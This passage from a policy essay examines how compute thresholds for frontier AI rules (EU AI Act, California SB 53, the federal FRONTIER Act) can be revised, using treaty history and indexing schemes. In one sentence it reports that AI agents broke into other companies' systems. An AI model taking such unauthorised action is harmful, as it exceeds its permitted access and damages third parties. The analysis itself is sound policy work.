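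The objection gets stronger when one tries to write the definition, because the exact threshold would matter far more for AI than the exact date did for the NPT. Suppose negotiators defined an "AI state" as one whose companies had trained a model above a certain level of training compute by the middle of 2025, and used Epoch AI's estimates to decide. A threshold of 10^26 operations would admit only the United States, and China would not accept it. A threshold of 10^25 would admit the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia, which qualifies through the oil company Aramco. It would exclude Britain, although much of Google's AI research takes place in London. Every government in the negotiations could work out which threshold suited it.

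The remaining objection is about fairness. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in a Pakistani newspaper, Mahmood (2026) argues that arms control between rivals has worked only at parity, or when the weaker side decided that an unfavourable deal was better than losing the competition. He puts China's production of AI computing power at about 4 percent of America's and the American laboratories' lead at six to twelve months. He says policymakers in Washington want to extend that lead to as much as two years before they negotiate, hoping that China will then settle for less.

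History gives some support to both sides. Japan accepted an inferior naval ratio in 1922, so a weaker power will sometimes sign an unequal treaty, but it ended the arrangement at the first opportunity. The NPT is far more unequal and has lasted much longer, but it favoured both the United States and the Soviet Union, so it didn't settle which rival would lead. A treaty that fixed an American lead over China would be more like the naval one, and the weaker party, China, would be the state whose participation mattered most.

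Supporters of unequal treaties answer that the leading countries can compensate the rest, as the NPT did with its promise of civilian nuclear technology. The equivalent for AI would be cheap access to strong models. That would be a weaker promise than the NPT's, because the supplier usually runs the model on its own servers and can cut off a foreign customer in seconds, while a reactor keeps working for a while after its owner quarrels with the seller. Downloadable weights would be a firmer guarantee, but a non-proliferation treaty would try to stop their release.

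### The governments outside

Most governments have had no part in the prominent AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations. A UN advisory body looked at seven of these initiatives in 2024 and found that seven countries, all of them rich, belonged to every one, and 118 countries belonged to none.

The UN responded by opening discussion of AI governance to all its members. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. It also created an independent scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any one country. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. China, by contrast, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters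 in Shanghai.

Developing countries have mostly used these debates to ask for computing power, training, data and a voice in the rules. Few have asked for a recognised class of AI powers that they might later join. That is sensible, because a promise of future admission would do little for a country without chips. But the Dialogue cannot allocate chips, and the panel has no authority over the governments and companies that can.

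Latecomers got further in radio because almost any government could spoil another's reception. Most countries have no comparable leverage over an American data centre. A few have something Washington needs, and the San Francisco Declaration's list of minerals, ports and power systems is a fair guide to what that is. The Philippines is one place where Pax Silica wants to build, on a site about the size of 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the plan as the ten governments signed.

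## How can a definition be kept open to revision, and at what cost?

Legislators want to regulate dangerous AI, but they use training compute as a proxy because they can measure it. Such a rule fails when its measure stops tracking what its drafters cared about. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), named this the "governance misspecification problem" in a 2024 paper. They borrowed the idea from AI safety research, where a system trained on a badly chosen reward learns to earn the reward without doing what its designers intended. Careless drafting can cause the legal version of this problem, and so can unforeseen technology. Better drafting helps only with the first cause, so someone also needs the power to update the measure.

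Anyone who can update a rule can also weaken it, but drafters can at least decide in advance who holds that power and what happens if nobody uses it.

### Agreements that run out

An expiry date shifts the burden of winning support from those who want to change a rule to those who want to keep it. In the ten-party agreement described earlier, a rule favours three parties and each of them can veto an amendment, so the other seven cannot change the rule unless all three consent. If the rule expires after ten years and renewal takes a simple majority, the three need votes from three of the other seven to keep it.

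The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that those whose effects were harder to predict were more likely to have a fixed term. Suppose an agreement will bring one side gains of 8 a year and the other 2, and nobody knows which side will do better. Over ten years, each government faces a gamble between 80 and 20. If they renegotiate after five years and split the gains equally from then on, the gamble is between 65 and 35. A cautious government would accept the narrower gamble even if renegotiating cost it something.

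Koremenos adds that a fixed term is less useful when results are noisy, because governments then learn little from the first period. This is a problem for AI. If reported accidents double in a year, dangerous models may be falling below the threshold, or companies may be using AI for more things.

An expiry date also doesn't guarantee reconsideration. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had one scheduled decision on how long it would last, and they made it permanent. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

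### Intelsat's interim bargain

Governments can also call the whole agreement provisional, as they did with the satellite operator Intelsat. In 1964 the United States was the only founder that could build and launch communications satellites. European governments did not want to fix the terms of a global system while they lacked that ability, so they insisted on interim arrangements.

Those arrangements gave Comsat, the American member, 61 percent of the investment and the votes. Later entrants could together receive no more than 17 percent, taken proportionally from the existing members' shares, so Comsat's share could never fall below 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83). Comsat also managed the system and could block any important decision, though it needed another 12.5 percent of the votes to pass one.

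The members had to report on a permanent arrangement by 1 January 1969 and then hold a conference. The talks opened in Washington in February 1969 and took more than two years. The new agreements came into force in February 1973, three years late. They tied each member's share to its actual use of the satellites, capped each member's vote at 40 percent, and moved management from Comsat to an international staff. By the mid-1980s the American share was about a quarter.

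The United States could have stalled, because the interim terms stayed in force until the members replaced them. But it wanted a single worldwide system and needed the Europeans to take part, because an international telephone call requires a ground station at each end and the Europeans were developing satellites of their own.

President Biden set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations but no date for a permanent one, and no other government had the leverage to insist on a date.

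### Europe's power to change 10^25

The European Union gave its executive, the European Commission, the power of revision. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, then has three months to block the change and can extend that period by three more. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time.

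The Commission does not appear to have used this power. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, still gives the threshold as 10^25. One difficulty is that cheaper computing is a reason to raise the threshold, while better training methods are a reason to lower it.

The Commission can correct individual cases without changing the 10^25 threshold, because crossing it only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the full duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on test results, the number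 of users and similar evidence. It could cover an efficient model of 3 × 10^24 operations this way without amending the text. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

California's SB 53 has no such procedure for models that its threshold misclassifies. Presumptions lead to fewer such mistakes, but they require officials who can judge a model on its merits. Presumptions also favour companies that can afford to argue, and a developer below the threshold can never be entirely sure it will stay outside the class.

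### How California took the power back

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have let officials rewrite its main definition every year. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, a state agency would have issued regulations to change the definition, and a new board would have approved them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and then convened an expert group. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended that lawmakers provide for replacing a metric as well as updating its value.

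The first versions of SB 53 kept a delegated power to redefine "large developer", as described in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Until 2027, the term would cover anyone who had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. From then on, the Attorney General would define it by regulation and could update it yearly, but the 10^26 threshold would apply until the first regulation was ready. The Attorney General could not extend the definition to poorer developers or those well behind the frontier. If such developers began to pose a serious risk, the Attorney General would have to take a proposal to the legislature.

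Legislators had removed the power by September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents, who included several technology trade groups. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and California's register of such reports gives no end date for the series.

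Another amendment from the same weeks has mattered more so far. The July draft required a large developer to publish a report with each new foundation model, regardless of its training compute. The September text excluded models trained with less than 10^26 operations. Without that change, Anthropic would probably have had to publish reports for the Claude models it trained below that threshold.

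| Rule | Who can change the definition? | What if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 10^25 stays |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, with a board's approval | The original definition stays |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | The Attorney General, within limits | 10^26 stays |
| SB 53, as enacted | The legislature and governor, after yearly advice | 10^26 stays |
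| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | The Commerce Department, upwards only; otherwise Congress | The thresholds stay |

The yearly review is still better than no review. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, presented it as the law's answer to the risk that more efficient training would let dangerous models fall below the threshold. The statute also states the purpose of each definition. As the California Department of Technology quotes it, "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Reviewers can check the threshold against that purpose, and on Anthropic's figures 10^26 already fails to meet it.

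However, advice takes time to become law. A California bill responding to a January 2027 report would normally pass that autumn and take effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of each house voted for it to take effect sooner. If training methods improve threefold a year, a threshold that was right when the report came out would be three times too high by then. The department also stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure, though it can still use such evidence.

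A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would let a commission adjust its 10^26 figure by regulation. This delegation would be especially useful because California's legislature cannot amend a law passed by voters unless the law allows it or voters approve the change.

### California's November report

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November, is separate from the statutory review. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) commissioned it in September from the Government Operations Agency, with a deadline of 16 November. The order called for advice on placing independent inspectors inside the laboratories, verifying the companies' safety documents, an emergency "kill switch", and a wider definition of the accidents that companies must report. It did not cover the compute threshold. The Department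 of Technology, which belongs to the same agency, has yet to submit its own report to the legislature.

The Governor of California's summary of the November report includes no proposal to change the 10^26 threshold. In a statement in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, welcomed the report's view that heavy spending on AI research should make a company a large frontier developer whatever its revenue. That change would cover a rich laboratory with nothing yet to sell. But if the threshold stays at 10^26, a laboratory that never trains a model above it would not be a frontier developer, however much it spent.

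Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on standards, verification and shutdown powers starting that month. The November proposals could therefore reach a vote before anyone takes up the definitions. In that case, much heavier new duties would depend on a threshold that the state's reviewers might soon replace.

The Carnegie Endowment had warned about this kind of sequence eight days before Newsom's announcement, in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The report argues that early implementation choices, including which companies the rules cover, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also warns that policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. It supports SB 53 on the grounds that the law produces evidence for better rules. But the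 law produces that evidence only for models inside the category, because developers need not publish anything about models outside it.

### Following the leaders automatically

Indexing updates a number by formula, without a new vote. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have adjusted its dollar thresholds for inflation every year. Inflation is easy to track because governments already publish an official index. To index an AI threshold, drafters first have to decide what it should follow.

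One option is to set a compute threshold as a share of the largest training run so far. Another is to lower the threshold as methods improve, so that it keeps covering models of the same ability. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third over the same period, the first option would quadruple the threshold each year, while the second would cut it to a third.

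| Years later | Fixed threshold | Share of the largest run | Fixed level of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After three years the two indexed thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,700. The first keeps the category small. GovAI forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep rising. But this index would also lift the duties on a model because somebody else had built a bigger one, which makes no sense if the model can still help an amateur make a pathogen. The second index deals with that problem but eventually covers a great many small developers.

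Both indexes need figures that companies keep secret. A developer could not work out its own status under the first without knowing how much compute its largest rival had used.

A California bill announced in December 2026 ranks companies instead. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories and limit the share of their computing power that they may spend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. This category cannot go out of date in the usual way, because there will always be a fastest five. It also cannot grow, so the bill would miss a sixth laboratory that was just as dangerous. A laboratory near the bottom of the list could leave it by letting a rival overtake it. That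 may be part of the purpose, since the bill is meant to slow the leaders down.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

All of California's arrangements depend on Congress not pre-empting them. Pre-emption means that a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules on a subject, as SB 53 does by stopping Californian cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling stops them from going further. Suppose Congress required safety reports for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California could require them from 10^25 under a floor but not under a ceiling, where its legislature would have no power to follow the advice from its yearly review. Anyone who wanted a different number would have to persuade the House, the president and usually 60 of the 100 senators. Today any state can revise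 its own definition, and the others can see the results.

Companies have a fair argument for a ceiling. CSIS found that existing frameworks differ on which businesses and model sizes they cover and on how quickly developers must report an incident. With a floor, a company operating nationally may have to follow the strictest state's rule on each point.

Congress has come close to acting several times. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a spending package (described in Government Technology), but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium would have suspended the states' rules without putting a federal definition in their place. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a frontier developer's policy blueprint and found that it specified pre-emption far more fully than threshold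 definitions or methods of measurement. If Congress enacted pre-emption first, the states would immediately lose their power to revise definitions, and a federal system for revising them might take years to build.

The current bills are more favorable to the states. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the FRONTIER Act's sponsor released a revised version with a federal floor on 19 November 2026. They considered its prospects in the next few months poor but well above zero. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

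Even a federal floor would influence California's definitions. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as the statute's purposes allow. If Congress set a floor with a threshold of 10^26, the department would need a good reason to recommend 10^25. The legislature could still choose the lower threshold, but it would be departing from SB 53's general preference for matching federal definitions.

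The Clean Air Act shows the risk of a compromise between federal preemption and state authority. Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but allowed an exception for any state that had adopted standards before 30 March 1966. Only California had. Other states may copy California's standards, but sixty years later they still cannot write their own. A federal AI law that exempted only the states with frontier AI statutes already in force would likewise restrict the power to write separate rules to a fixed group of states.

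### The price of reopening a rule

Revising a threshold can burden developers by changing their obligations during a training run. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations on 10,000 chips takes nearly five months, so a company could start it below a threshold of 10^26 and finish it above a new threshold of 10^25. This hardly matters for SB 53's reporting duties, because the extra report costs a small fraction of what the training cost. It would matter a great deal if companies above the threshold had to wait for a licence. Legislators can exempt runs already under way, but that gives developers a reason to start runs before the new threshold takes effect.

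Revising a threshold in secret is worse for developers than revising it often. Under the White House's review of frontier models, the government can change its threshold without telling the public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, which officials would update, so that developers know whether a review applies to them.

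Each review is also another chance to lobby. A company that would save $10 million a year by leaving a category can justify spending a few million on every review, which a small advocacy group can't afford. Officials also depend on a small pool of experts. Since working on Carnegie's report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports. The people who revise a definition will often know the people it covers well, though this doesn't imply bad faith. In the 1990s, the US repeatedly raised its computer limits based largely on evidence from the manufacturers.

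The last risk is that revision weakens a rule. Besides removing the Attorney General's power from SB 53 between July and September 2025, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped the audits due to start in 2030, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A year later, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Newsom issued an order asking for a wider definition of those incidents, so revision may strengthen the law in 2027.

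Drafters who fear that a rule will be weakened can make it easier to tighten than to loosen. The ozone treaty did this by scheduling deeper cuts that took a large majority to stop. The FRONTIER Act would be easier to loosen, because only Congress could lower its thresholds. This protects small companies from an overeager regulator, but the only change officials could make quickly would be to release developers from the rules. If Congress later barred states from going beyond the federal minimum, no state could make up for that with stricter rules of its own.
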